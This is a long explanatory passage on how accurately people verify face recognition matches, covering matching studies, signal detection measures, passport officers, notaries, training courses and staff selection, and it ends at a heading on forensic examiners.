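# Human review of face recognition matches: how accurate reviewers are and what their oversight can catch

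## The reviewer's task and why strangers' faces are hard to match

Face recognition software measures how alike two photographs of faces are. Police forces use it to identify people on security video, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and passport offices use it to look for applicants who already hold a document under another name. The software makes mistakes, and most rules on its use rely on a person to catch them. Before a police officer acts on a match, somebody should look at the photographs and decide whether they show the same person.

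Psychologists call that decision face matching. They were already measuring how accurately people do it in the 1990s, when the practical questions concerned photo credit cards and security cameras. They found high error rates, and later studies have repeatedly found the same. These findings matter for human review because reviewers can remove only the errors they notice. Reviewers often work fast and with little or no training, and nearly all the faces they compare belong to strangers.

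### From camera still to investigative lead

A police search starts with a probe, a photograph of the person the police want to identify. The software finds the face in the probe and converts it into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). It then compares this vector with the stored vector of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. In the system Carragher and Hancock used, the score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from −1 to +1, and a score of 0.40 or more counted as a match.

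The agency that runs the system chooses this cut-off, called the threshold. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a higher threshold produces fewer possible matches and fewer wrong ones, but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

The software ranks the database photographs by score and returns the most similar ones as a candidate list. A reviewer goes through the list and either picks a candidate or rejects them all. In England and Wales the reviewer is a specially trained operator, who searches the custody photographs in the Police National Database. An operator who finds a match passes it to an investigating officer, who compares the images again and considers the other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, found that the algorithm used on this database returned the right person in 99% of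 searches when that person was in it, so most of the remaining risk of error in those searches comes from the people reading the list. Under American guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, somebody should also judge before the search whether the probe is good enough to use.

Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, reconstructed one American search from the court papers in Williams v. City of Detroit, a lawsuit over the first publicly reported wrongful arrest that followed a face recognition match. A surveillance camera had recorded a theft, and the three stills taken from the video had few pixels on the face. The Michigan State Police analyst noted the poor quality of the probe, the image used for the search, but the search went ahead. Two commercial algorithms each compared the probe with about 49 million driving licence and arrest photographs, and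 each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth on one list. The other list had no picture of him, and his current licence photograph, which was also in the database, appeared on neither. Williams was not the thief, but the analyst saw several features in common between the probe and the expired photograph and chose him as the investigative lead, the person for detectives to look into.

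In that search, one of a man's two licence photographs ranked ninth out of 49 million and the other fell outside the first 243, so a score depends heavily on the particular picture. Both lists were the same length, so the system probably returned a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. A fixed-length list always has somebody in first place, even when the person in the probe is not in the database. Researchers call a list without that person a target-absent list, and the only correct response to it is to reject everyone.

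### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Phones that unlock by face and electronic passport gates both perform one-to-one checks. The user claims an identity, and the software compares one live face with one stored photograph. The software can wrongly reject a mated pair (two pictures of the same person) or wrongly accept a non-mated pair (pictures of two different people). The second error is a false positive by the software. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that the software accepts at a given threshold.

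A police search is one-to-many, so small error rates add up. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would return about 49 strangers above the threshold.

Human review can also be one-to-many or one-to-one. An analyst who reads a candidate list performs a small one-to-many search, while a colleague who then compares the probe with the chosen candidate makes a one-to-one comparison. In live facial recognition, where cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, the software searches the whole watchlist, but the officer on the street compares only two pictures, the passer-by and the supposed match. In every case, the software has already sorted the database by likeness, so the wrong candidates who reach the reviewer are the people who most resemble the probe, rather than random strangers.

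### One person, many different photographs

Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred photo, but this is a poor guide to how well they can match strangers' faces. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) demonstrated the difference with a card-sorting task in *Variability in photos of the same face*. For each of two Dutch celebrities, they downloaded the first 20 photographs that showed her face roughly from the front with nothing covering it, and printed them in greyscale. Twenty British students who did not know either woman sorted the 40 shuffled cards into piles, one per person, with no time limit and without being told how many people the photos showed.

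The correct answer was two piles, but the students made a median of 7.5, with a range of three to 16. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the women sorted the same cards, almost all made two perfect piles. The photographs therefore contained enough information for the task, but the British students did not know how those two faces vary from one picture to the next.

Photographs of the same person differ because a face moves within milliseconds and ages over decades, blood flow and health alter the skin, and lighting and cameras vary. Someone who knows the person has seen their face across hundreds of such conditions. Someone who doesn't know the person has only one or two pictures and has to guess which differences come from the face and which from the photograph. People get little correction for such guesses in everyday life, because someone who fails to recognize a slight acquaintance in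 the street takes the acquaintance for a stranger and never learns of the mistake.

In a further experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had students rate 480 photographs of 40 British celebrities for likeness on a seven-point scale. For every celebrity, some pictures were rated better likenesses than others. Better-known celebrities received higher likeness ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. Pictures that would have met passport rules averaged 3.92, compared with 4.23 for the rest. Jenkins and colleagues concluded that photographs are unsuitable as proof of identity. That is a strong claim to base on celebrity pictures, because their styling and lighting probably vary more than those of ordinary passport portraits, but the basic difficulty applies to any photograph of a stranger.

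Almost all the British students' mistakes came from splitting one woman into several people, which for a reviewer is the error of rejecting a true match. On average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. How often people accept the wrong person depends on how similar that person looks, and Jenkins and colleagues picked the two women for being famous in one country and unknown in another, rather than for how alike they looked. Their result therefore doesn't show that people seldom accept a false match.

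### Different people who look alike

Kemp, Towell and Pike tested that at the tills of a London supermarket and published the study in 1997. Banks had begun to print customers' photographs on credit cards to stop fraud. According to The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit*, a news report on the researchers' conference talk, six regular cashiers served 44 students who posed as shoppers. Each student carried four cards, which showed the student as they looked that day, the student with cosmetic changes, someone who resembled the student, and someone who did not.

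The cashiers accepted 64% of the cards with a lookalike's photograph and 35% of those that showed a person of different appearance. They also rejected 14% of the valid cards. The researchers had warned them to watch for fraud, and Kemp expected detection to be worse in normal work. The study had only six cashiers, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to cashiers in general. Still, resemblance alone is hard to accept as the reason they passed 35% of the cards showing someone of different appearance. Cashiers who know that honest customers often look unlike their own photographs have to tolerate some mismatch, which also makes it easier for impostors to pass.

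Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, tested face matching without the shop or the social pressure, using close to ideal pictures. Participants saw a still of an unfamiliar man from good-quality video above photographs of ten similar-looking men. The target was among the ten in half the arrays, and participants had to pick him out or say that he was absent. The researchers had taken all the pictures on the same day and in good light, but participants still made errors on about 30% of arrays, both when the target was present and when he was absent, according to *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*. Those error rates were for full-face images, and participants did worse when the viewpoint or expression differed between the still and the photographs.

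In later experiments in the series, people still made many errors when every array contained the target, so uncertainty about whether he was there did not explain the errors. The use of a single still did not explain them either, since participants who could replay a short video clip as often as they wanted did only slightly better. In the last experiment, Bruce and colleagues found that people matched faces mainly by external features, such as the hair.

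Hair is a reasonable cue for matching photographs taken on the same day, but a bad one when they are taken half a year apart. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes a 2013 experiment by Megreya and colleagues that measured how accuracy changes with the time between photographs. With same-day photographs, participants found the target in 79% of ten-face arrays and recognized 90% of pairs showing the same person. With photographs taken several months apart, the figures fell to 58% and 70%.

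People also rely on cues unrelated to identity. Taubert, van Golde and Verstraten (2017), in *Who is the Usual Suspect?*, showed 24 students a five-second clip of a woman and then asked them to pick her out from four faces. The students wrongly chose faces that looked straight at them more often than faces that looked to the side. They had to remember the woman's face briefly, whereas a reviewer can see both pictures at once, so the effect may be weaker in review work.

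A ten-face array is a reasonable small-scale version of a candidate list, but it is easier to judge. Bruce and colleagues chose their lookalikes from a limited set of men, while software can search millions of photographs for them. Reviewers made even more errors in tests that used lists of that kind.

### How well people do on standard tests

The Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill published in 2010, lets psychologists compare people's accuracy on the same 168 pairs of greyscale photographs. All the photographs show the face from the front in good light. Half the pairs are mated, with two pictures of the same person taken by different cameras in a single session. Burton and his colleagues chose people who looked alike for the non-mated pairs. The 300 untrained people who took the test answered 89.9% of the pairs correctly, with 92% on mated and 88% on non-mated pairs.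 Merino and colleagues treat that as about the best that untrained people can achieve, since the people in the pictures had no time to age, change their hair or gain weight between photographs.

A 40-pair short version is harder. In its published norms, cited in *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, 194 people averaged 81%, with individual scores ranging from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%. On the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a passport-style portrait with a student card photograph taken on average 8.8 months earlier or later, 60 untrained people averaged 66%.

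An untrained person comparing two clear photographs of strangers' faces makes a mistake on about one pair in ten under the best conditions and about one in three under realistic ones. For anyone staffing a review desk, the differences between individuals matter at least as much as these averages. Accuracy also varies widely among people who match faces for a living. In one test, passport officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, and their average was no better than that of untrained participants.

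It is still unclear why some people are so much better at matching faces than others, partly because researchers know far more about which conditions hurt performance than about how people compare faces. *Understanding face matching* (2022) reports comparatively little progress towards a theory of the process.

### Poor images

The tests above used clear pictures. Surveillance stills are often dark and blurred, and the face may occupy a tiny part of the frame. The usual measure of facial resolution is the number of pixels between the pupils. A U.S. committee that writes forensic standards advises that face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels.

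Merino and colleagues tested people on images far below that range. They took pairs of police mugshots of men, shrank one picture in each pair until the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart, enlarged it back to normal size and left the other picture sharp. A hundred untrained students and university employees judged 320 such pairs, with 15 seconds for each. To imitate a candidate list, the researchers used an algorithm to select hard pairs, meaning pictures of different men with high similarity scores and pictures of the same man with low ones. They then ran the same algorithm on the degraded pairs, at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of one in 10,000.

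| Pixels between pupils | People correct, mated pairs | People correct, non-mated pairs | People's average certainty | Software correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy over all pairs fell by almost half between the top row and the bottom, from 66.2% to 35.9%, while certainty dropped by less than nine percentage points. Merino and colleagues describe the result at 10 pixels as chance and the result at 5 pixels as below chance. That reading needs correcting because participants could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. The certainty scale gave a firm answer full weight, a "probably" half weight and an "unsure" none, so at most 29.3% of answers at 5 pixels can have been "unsure".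 Without those, at most 51% of the remaining answers were right, so participants who chose an answer at 5 pixels did no better than guessing. At 10 pixels the same calculation allows up to 66%, so they may still have been getting some useful information from the picture.

The comparison with the software raises doubts about human review. Between 10 and 30 pixels, the algorithm was right on at least 95% of the pairs and the participants on at most 66%, so a participant who disagreed with it would nearly always have been wrong. At 5 pixels, the algorithm accepted about two thirds of the non-mated pairs, but the participants were guessing too and could not reliably have caught those errors. The experiment varied only the resolution, while real footage also has odd angles and harsh shadows, so the results don't show at what resolution an actual search becomes worthless.

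Forensic training does not make up for a lack of detail in an image. In a study by Norell and colleagues, summarized by Merino and colleagues, 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance images of three quality levels. The experts were right on 94% to 99% of the best images and on 45% to 54% of the worst. They also drew less certain conclusions when quality was lower, as an investigator would want.

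Knowing a person helps viewers recognize them in poor images, but training does not. Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, showed people low-grade security footage and later asked them which of a set of good photographs showed someone from the clips. Viewers who knew the people in the footage recognized them well. Those who did not know them performed poorly, including police officers with experience of identification. In *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, participants matched faces recovered from reflections in a photographed person's eyes. Those who knew the faces were right 84% of the time, and those who did not were right 71% of the time. A colleague or relative may thus be able to name a suspect from footage in which a trained stranger could not recognize him.

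### Faces from other ethnic groups

People match and remember faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from other groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. The usual explanation is experience, which fits the card-sorting results. Someone who has grown up among faces of one kind has learned how those faces differ from each other and how much a single face can change. With less familiar kinds of faces, people are more likely to mistake two strangers for one person, or photographs of one stranger for several people.

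The size of the effect is hard to measure in a difficult matching task. Merino and colleagues report a test by Jeckeln and colleagues in which 105 untrained people, about half of them Black and half White, judged 20 hard pairs of Black and White faces. Median accuracy was between 56% and 64%. Scores this close to chance leave little room for a difference between groups to show. Merino and colleagues balanced their own pairs between African American and White men but left demographic influences to later research.

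Poor images can also make matching harder for reviewers of any background. In an experiment by Keval and Sasse with closed-circuit television stills, the 80 participants said that at the lowest video quality they could not see the inner features of faces clearly, particularly on darker skin, and relied on the outer features instead. *Police use of facial recognition* notes that, at some settings, some versions of the software are more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than White people. If a reviewer is also worst at telling apart the faces that the software most often confuses, the reviewer is least able to catch errors where they are most common.

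### Sensitivity, criterion and AUC

A percentage of correct answers depends on both how well a reviewer can tell mated from non-mated pairs and how readily the reviewer says "same". Someone who accepted every pair would score 100% on mated pairs without any skill. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence.

The theory assumes that each pair of photographs gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression of likeness. Over many pairs, the impressions from mated pairs form a bell curve, and those from non-mated pairs form an overlapping curve of the same shape and width, centred lower. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off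 relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

Both follow from two proportions. Let H be the hit rate, the share of mated pairs that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of non-mated pairs that the reviewer accepts, which are the reviewer's false positives. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then:

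d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A c of 0 means the reviewer favours neither answer, a negative c means the reviewer leans towards "same", and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards "different". Some studies count a detected impostor as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

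Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of mated pairs and 20% of non-mated pairs. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and her c is 0. A second reviewer accepts 90% of mated pairs and 34% of non-mated pairs. His d′ is 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69, almost the same, but his c is −0.43. He distinguishes mated from non-mated pairs about as well as she does but has a lower cut-off for accepting a pair, so for every hundred pairs of each kind he finds ten more true matches and accepts 14 more false ones. A police force that praised him for his 90% would be rewarding his greater willingness to accept pairs rather than greater skill.

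The example is realistic. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, participants judged 84 pairs before any of them received help from software. Their average d′ was about 1.6 to 1.7, and their average c was 0.36, which means they leaned towards "different". The supermarket cashiers leaned towards accepting. They accepted 86% of valid cards and 64% of cards with a lookalike's photograph, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about −0.7. The cashiers' figures pool six people and are rough, but the contrast in c is large. A plausible reason is that refusing a card means confronting a customer, whereas clicking "different" in an online experiment has no such consequence.

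Both formulas need a yes-or-no answer, and they break down at the extremes, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers make a small adjustment for anyone with a perfect score on one kind of pair. Many tests instead ask for a rating, for instance from "certainly different" to "certainly the same", and software produces a score in any case. Here the convenient measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one takes each possible cut-off on the scale in turn and plots H against F. The area beneath it has a simple meaning, the chance that a randomly chosen mated pair receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-mated pair, with ties counting half:

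AUC = P(mated rating > non-mated rating) + ½ × P(ratings equal)

Suppose three mated pairs receive the ratings 5, 4 and 2, and three non-mated pairs receive 3, 2 and 1. The mated pair has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible comparisons and ties in one, so the AUC is 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Under the bell-curve assumptions, both reviewers in the example above would have an AUC of about 0.88. Because the AUC covers every cut-off, it can be used to compare a cautious person, a rash one and an algorithm fairly, but it does not show how many wrong matches any of them will accept at the cut-off they actually use.

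## Passport officers, experience and training courses

Psychologists who tested working staff found that the non-specialists who do most identity checks get almost no benefit from years on the job, and little or none from the usual training courses. Rules that rely on a person to check a face match are usually written on the assumption that daily experience or a course makes staff better at it than the students in most experiments.

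### Three tests at the Sydney Passport Office

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on ordinary working days. The officers mainly decided who was eligible for a passport. They routinely compared applicants with their identity photographs, compared old and new photographs at renewals, and looked for fraudulent duplicate applications. They had done the job for an average of eight years and seven months, with experience ranging from recent recruits to officers with more than 20 years' service. All but three had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature.

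In the live test, 30 officers sat at their desks with laptops while 34 students acted as applicants. Each student handed over a card with a code number, the officer typed in the number, and the laptop showed a photograph for ten seconds. The photograph showed either that student or another student who looked similar. The students could not see the screen and did not know which cards were valid, so their behavior could not reveal the answer. Each officer judged about 13 valid photographs and about as many fraudulent ones.

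The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Their task was easier than real passport work in two respects. The photographs were only a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be several years old. The researchers also had to choose each lookalike from a diverse group of just 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a document whose owner resembles him or change his appearance to match the photograph.

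Two years later, 21 of the student applicants supplied a new photograph and a scan of their current passport or driving licence. Twenty-seven officers, ten of whom had also taken the live test, and 38 students from the University of New South Wales compared the new photographs with the two-year-old ones and with the official ones. Each person judged 84 pairs at their own pace. The two groups together recognized only 70.9% of the mated pairs but rejected 89.4% of the non-mated pairs, and the officers were not significantly more accurate overall than the students. The officers had a small advantage with mated pairs that included an official photograph, which the students found especially hard. The officers also took much longer to decide.

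These error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.6 in the live test and 1.8 in the photograph test. The criterion shifted from about −0.24, a slight leaning towards "same", to about 0.35, a leaning towards "different". White and colleagues suggest that the photograph test produced many false rejections because a document photograph becomes less like its owner over the years without becoming more like anybody else. Old photographs therefore mainly cause reviewers to reject genuine owners.

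Thirty officers also took the 40-pair version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test. They averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% in the published norms. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from about six percentage points below the norms to two points above, so any benefit from the job is probably small. The officers saw each pair for only six seconds, which may have lowered their scores, since they worked slowly when they could set their own pace.

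Across the three tests, some officers made no mistakes, while a substantial share scored below 70%. Length of service was not significantly correlated with accuracy in any of the tests. The correlation was −0.24 in the live test, practically zero in the photograph test and −0.11 in the Glasgow test. With about 30 officers each, the tests could have missed a small benefit of experience.

### Notaries, bank staff and police officers

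A much larger study, *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* (Papesh, 2018), makes that less likely. In the United States, notaries witness signatures on property deeds and other legal documents, and they have to verify who is signing. The paper describes a case in which a notary got it wrong. In 2008, a group of criminals murdered Clifford Lambert, a Palm Springs art dealer, and one of them posed as him. The notary accepted the impostor and witnessed a transfer of power of attorney, which the group used to take about $200,000 from Lambert's accounts. The notary had also taken a fingerprint for his journal, which eventually led to the conviction of six people.

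Papesh gave an online test to 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students. Each of the 30 trials showed a recent photograph beside a mock driving licence. When both showed the same person, the two photographs were on average a year and a half apart. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.70 for the notaries, 1.77 for the bank employees and 1.87 for the students, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the groups. Neither years of experience nor the number of identity checks per week predicted accuracy.

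Accuracy fell somewhat with age, which could have hidden a benefit of experience, because the most experienced people tend to be the oldest. Papesh therefore looked separately at professionals aged 30 to 50. Those who checked more than ten identity documents in an average week did no better than those who checked fewer or none. However, the busiest group had only 39 people, and ten checks a week is far below the workload at an airport.

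Results from busier workplaces are similar. The 2018 review *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that German federal police officers who check passports at airports also make errors and differ widely from one another. The 2019 review *Super‐recognizers* cites the same research, by Wirth and Carbon, as evidence that trained identity checkers do no better than students. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three experiments with security staff and untrained people, in which neither professional status nor the type of security job affected how well people verified identity cards.

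Weatherford and colleagues mention one contrary result, in which 204 staff from an Australian government agency matched photographs more accurately than novices, with a somewhat larger advantage on harder tests. The novices were online workers paid two dollars to take part, so the staff may just have tried harder. Even if the staff were more skilled, this doesn't show that the job made them so, since people who are good with faces may be more likely to apply for such work or stay in it.

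### Why practice does not help

White and colleagues suggest that passport officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. An impostor who obtains a passport has no reason to report the mistake, so to the officer the case looks like a correct decision. An honest applicant whom the officer wrongly challenges will probably protest and provide more proof. Officers are therefore more likely to hear about false rejections than false acceptances, and those who adjust to the complaints will become more lenient without becoming more accurate.

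Papesh raises the related possibility that daily practice with honest customers makes checkers too tolerant of differences, as it may have done with the supermarket cashiers. Her own data support this only weakly. The notaries leaned slightly more towards "same" than the students did (criterion −0.25 versus −0.01, with the sign convention used here), but the analysis mildly favoured no difference between the groups.

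White and colleagues add that officers may not know how hard the task is, because familiar faces are so easy to recognize. An officer who believes he is nearly always right has no reason to look for a better method.

White, Kemp and Jenkins (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, told participants after each pair of faces whether their answer was correct. Accuracy on a standard test improved over the trials, and in a second experiment the benefit carried over to new faces in very varied photographs. Other researchers have since described the improvement as minor and limited to people who started with the lowest scores, and at least one other study of feedback had less encouraging results. Lack of feedback is therefore unlikely to fully explain reviewers' errors, and someone who learns that an answer was wrong still has to work out what to look for next time.

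Labelled examples may help people compare faces. In *Examples Improve Facial Identity Comparison*, participants could consult pairs of photographs marked as showing the same person or different people while they worked. They were more accurate than a group without examples. The benefit was mostly among weaker performers, and it persisted after the examples were removed.

### What professional courses teach

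Most organisations rely on courses to improve their staff's face matching, but when Towler, Kemp and colleagues published *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), they knew of only one published evaluation of a professional course before their own. In that earlier evaluation, from the 1970s, Woodhead, Baddeley and Simmonds found that a three-day course for police officers did not improve performance on any of their tests.

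Researchers reviewed the slides and online modules of eleven training courses. Government agencies in Australia, Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States ran nine of them, and a private biometrics company ran the other two. Most lasted a single day. All taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces one feature at a time, and included practical exercises with feedback. Most also explained how lighting, camera angle and distance change a face's appearance. Fewer than half mentioned that matching strangers' faces is difficult, only two referred to research on error rates, and just one cited any evidence for its own methods. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of police, border and forensic agencies, publishes international guidelines for such courses, but these cite no such evidence either.

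Towler and colleagues then tested four of the courses. Participants matched different pairs of faces before and after the training, and the researchers compared any change with the change in a control group.

| Course | People trained | Tests | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour each | 60 psychology students | Clear same-day pairs; everyday photographs taken months apart, with and without a four-second limit | None on any test |
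| Half-day course in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | Clear same-day pairs; a sharp photograph with a sharp or a poor video still | None on any test |
| Three-day course in person | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | Clear same-day pairs; pairs typical of police casework | Small gain on clear pairs, none on casework pairs |

The short courses almost certainly had no useful effect. The online courses' results were 33 to 111 times more likely if the training did nothing than if it improved accuracy. The half-day course's results were 5 to 14 times more likely. More than half of the half-day trainees had already had some training, which might have left them little to gain, but the 99 who reported no earlier training did not improve either.

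The three-day course introduced police staff to the slow, systematic method of forensic facial examiners, the specialists who compare faces for criminal investigations. Trainees improved on the Glasgow test, reaching 93%, and on a test that included upside-down faces. On the casework test, which paired a good photograph such as a mugshot with a poorer image such as a security camera still, they scored 72% after the course, compared with 71% for the control group of students. One of the course's feedback exercises had even used the first version of that test.

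Towler and colleagues suggest that the casework images may have lacked the detail needed for feature comparison, which fits the evidence on low resolution. If so, the method is least useful for the images police most often need help with. Trainees also did not develop two signs of examiners' expertise. After the course, their ratings of individual features were no better at indicating whether two photos showed the same person, and turning the faces upside down reduced their accuracy as much as before.

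Towler and colleagues asked the half-day trainees whether the course had made them more accurate, and 93% said yes, compared with 31% of a control group that had taken a course on resolving conflicts. This matters because many organisations accept course attendance as proof of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. A course that raises confidence without raising accuracy could make staff less willing to doubt their own judgment, although the study did not measure this.

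### Face shape, ears and facial marks

The courses may fail because they tell trainees to compare features without telling them which features matter. Many courses also teach trainees to classify features, for example by labelling a face as round, square or diamond-shaped, and to count matching labels as evidence that two photographs show the same person. Towler, White and Kemp tested the face-shape method in 2014 and found that it did not improve accuracy. This may be because many people have round faces, so two photographs with the same label can show different people. The apparent shape also changes with the distance between face and camera, so two photographs of the same person may get different labels.

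In 2017, the same three researchers looked for more useful features. They asked forensic facial examiners and novices to rate how similar 11 features were in each pair of photographs, and calculated how well the ratings for each feature separated pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. The examiners' ratings were most informative for the ears and for facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, and least informative for face shape and the mouth. Novices said they paid most attention to the eyes and face shape.

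Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, based a short set of slides on this finding. In the slides, they advised participants to compare the ears and facial marks, explained the parts of the ear and showed worked examples. They gave a second group similar slides with advice to compare face shape and the mouth, and a control group read about conflict resolution.

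Sixty students took part in the first experiment, 20 in each group. The AUC of those who learned about ears and marks rose from 0.83 to 0.88, while the scores of the other two groups did not change significantly. The control group had started at 0.87, so some of the apparent gain could come from the uneven start. However, the difference in improvement remained when the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

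The second experiment used different photographs and 121 online participants, who typically spent about five and a half minutes on the slides. On the Glasgow test, accuracy rose from 81% to 86% in the group that learned about ears and marks and fell from 81% to 74% in the group that learned about face shape and the mouth. Towler and colleagues describe these changes as a 6% improvement and a 9% decrease, which are proportions of the starting scores, not percentage points. In the group that became less accurate, 86% of participants believed the training had helped them.

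The benefit on the Glasgow test came from non-mated pairs, where participants became better at noticing that the two photographs showed different people. This reflected greater sensitivity rather than a general reluctance to say "same". Mistaking two people for one is the right error to reduce for a passport office worried about impostors. When one photograph in each pair was of low quality, participants again became better at rejecting non-mated pairs, but the overall gain was not significant.

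In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) tested the same slides on a harder task, in which one of the two faces wore a surgical-style mask that hid the nose, mouth and chin but not the ears. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.8% among the 46 trained participants and stayed at about 72% among the 44 controls. The trained group's average d′ rose from 1.32 to 1.56. The trained group also improved on AUC, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, but not by significantly more than the control group. Trained participants also became slower, typically taking 5.7 seconds per pair instead of 4.5.

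The advice about ears has not always worked. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (2018), Megreya and Bindemann only told people which feature to look at. Accuracy improved with the eyebrows, did not change with the eyes and got worse with the ears. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce these results with other photographs. They suggest that the pictures and explanations in the longer training may be necessary. The most useful feature may also depend on the photographs, since long hair can cover the ears and image compression can hide a small mole.

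Neither study of the slides tested professionals. Two of the training's developers, Towler and White, also worked on the study of masked faces. Both studies measured accuracy immediately after the training, and Carragher and colleagues say further research is needed to find out how long, if at all, the improvement lasts. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) reported that several Australian and international organisations were already looking to adopt the method. The slides take little time to use, but an organisation that adopts them should test its staff again some months later to check whether the gain has lasted.

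Later work also suggests that training has limited benefits. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025) reports low correlations between different matching tasks and argues that training on one of them will mostly improve narrow skills. That would fit the results of the three-day course, whose trainees got better at clear pairs but not at casework. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) puts the benefit of training at around 6% at best, with some courses achieving nothing.

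### Long mentorship

Forensic facial examiners are generally more accurate than novices, so either training can work under some conditions or the profession attracts and selects people who were already good at comparing faces. Examiners take more rigorous courses than reviewers do, and they work for a long time under senior colleagues who comment on both their decisions and their reasoning. They therefore have their mistakes explained to them regularly, which passport officers do not.

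Some experimental evidence supports learning from colleagues. Dowsett and Burton had people match faces in pairs and found that the weaker partner was more accurate afterwards when working alone. An examiner's mentorship lasts much longer than this, and Towler and colleagues could not say how much of examiners' accuracy comes from mentoring rather than natural ability or motivation. They recommend following trainees over time. Even if mentoring works, it may not suit a border desk. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that examiners' advantage appears only when they have enough time to compare features slowly.

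### Selecting staff instead of training them

White and colleagues concluded that passport offices should test applicants for face matching ability and hire those who do well. The differences between officers were large, and earlier studies had found that people's scores stay fairly stable when they repeat the same test. Hiring this way would also benefit an employer immediately, while years of experience do not seem to help.

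The case for selecting officers by test depends on how well their scores predict performance at work. Among the 28 officers who took both the Glasgow test and the live test, Glasgow scores had a correlation of 0.43 with success at spotting impostors. They did not correlate with performance on valid photographs, probably because nearly everyone did well on those. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the selection test. With a correlation of 0.43, they would be expected to score about 0.34 standard deviations above the mean at spotting impostors. The five-point gain from the training on ears and facial marks was similar, at about 0.36 standard deviations of the trainees' starting scores.

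Hiring only the top tenth would raise the expected advantage to about 0.75 standard deviations, so selection is clearly the better option only when an employer can reject most applicants. These are rough figures from a small sample. The true correlation is probably higher, because each officer faced only about 13 impostors, so luck must have affected the scores. A longer selection test with realistic photographs should predict performance better, and White and colleagues recommend that such tests resemble the job. Some police forces already select super-recognizers, people with exceptional natural ability, and *Selecting police super-recognisers* found that people chosen by testing were about as accurate as trained examiners.

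An employer could both select and train its reviewers, though the benefits would probably overlap. In the first experiment on ears and facial marks, training seemed to help mainly the people who started with low scores, and a good selection test would have screened out many of them. Selection is harder to apply to an existing workforce. An office that tests its current staff may find that some of its longest-serving officers are among the least accurate, and it would then have to move them to other work or keep relying on their decisions.

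## Forensic facial examiners in the 2018 comparison test

Forensic facial examiners are the main exception to the finding that professionals match strangers' faces no better than students. They have outperformed untrained people in several studies, and some give evidence in criminal trials. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, compared them with other specialists, students and software. Examiners did well on average, but their accuracy varied so much between individuals that a court can infer little about any one witness from the average.

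### How an examiner compares two faces

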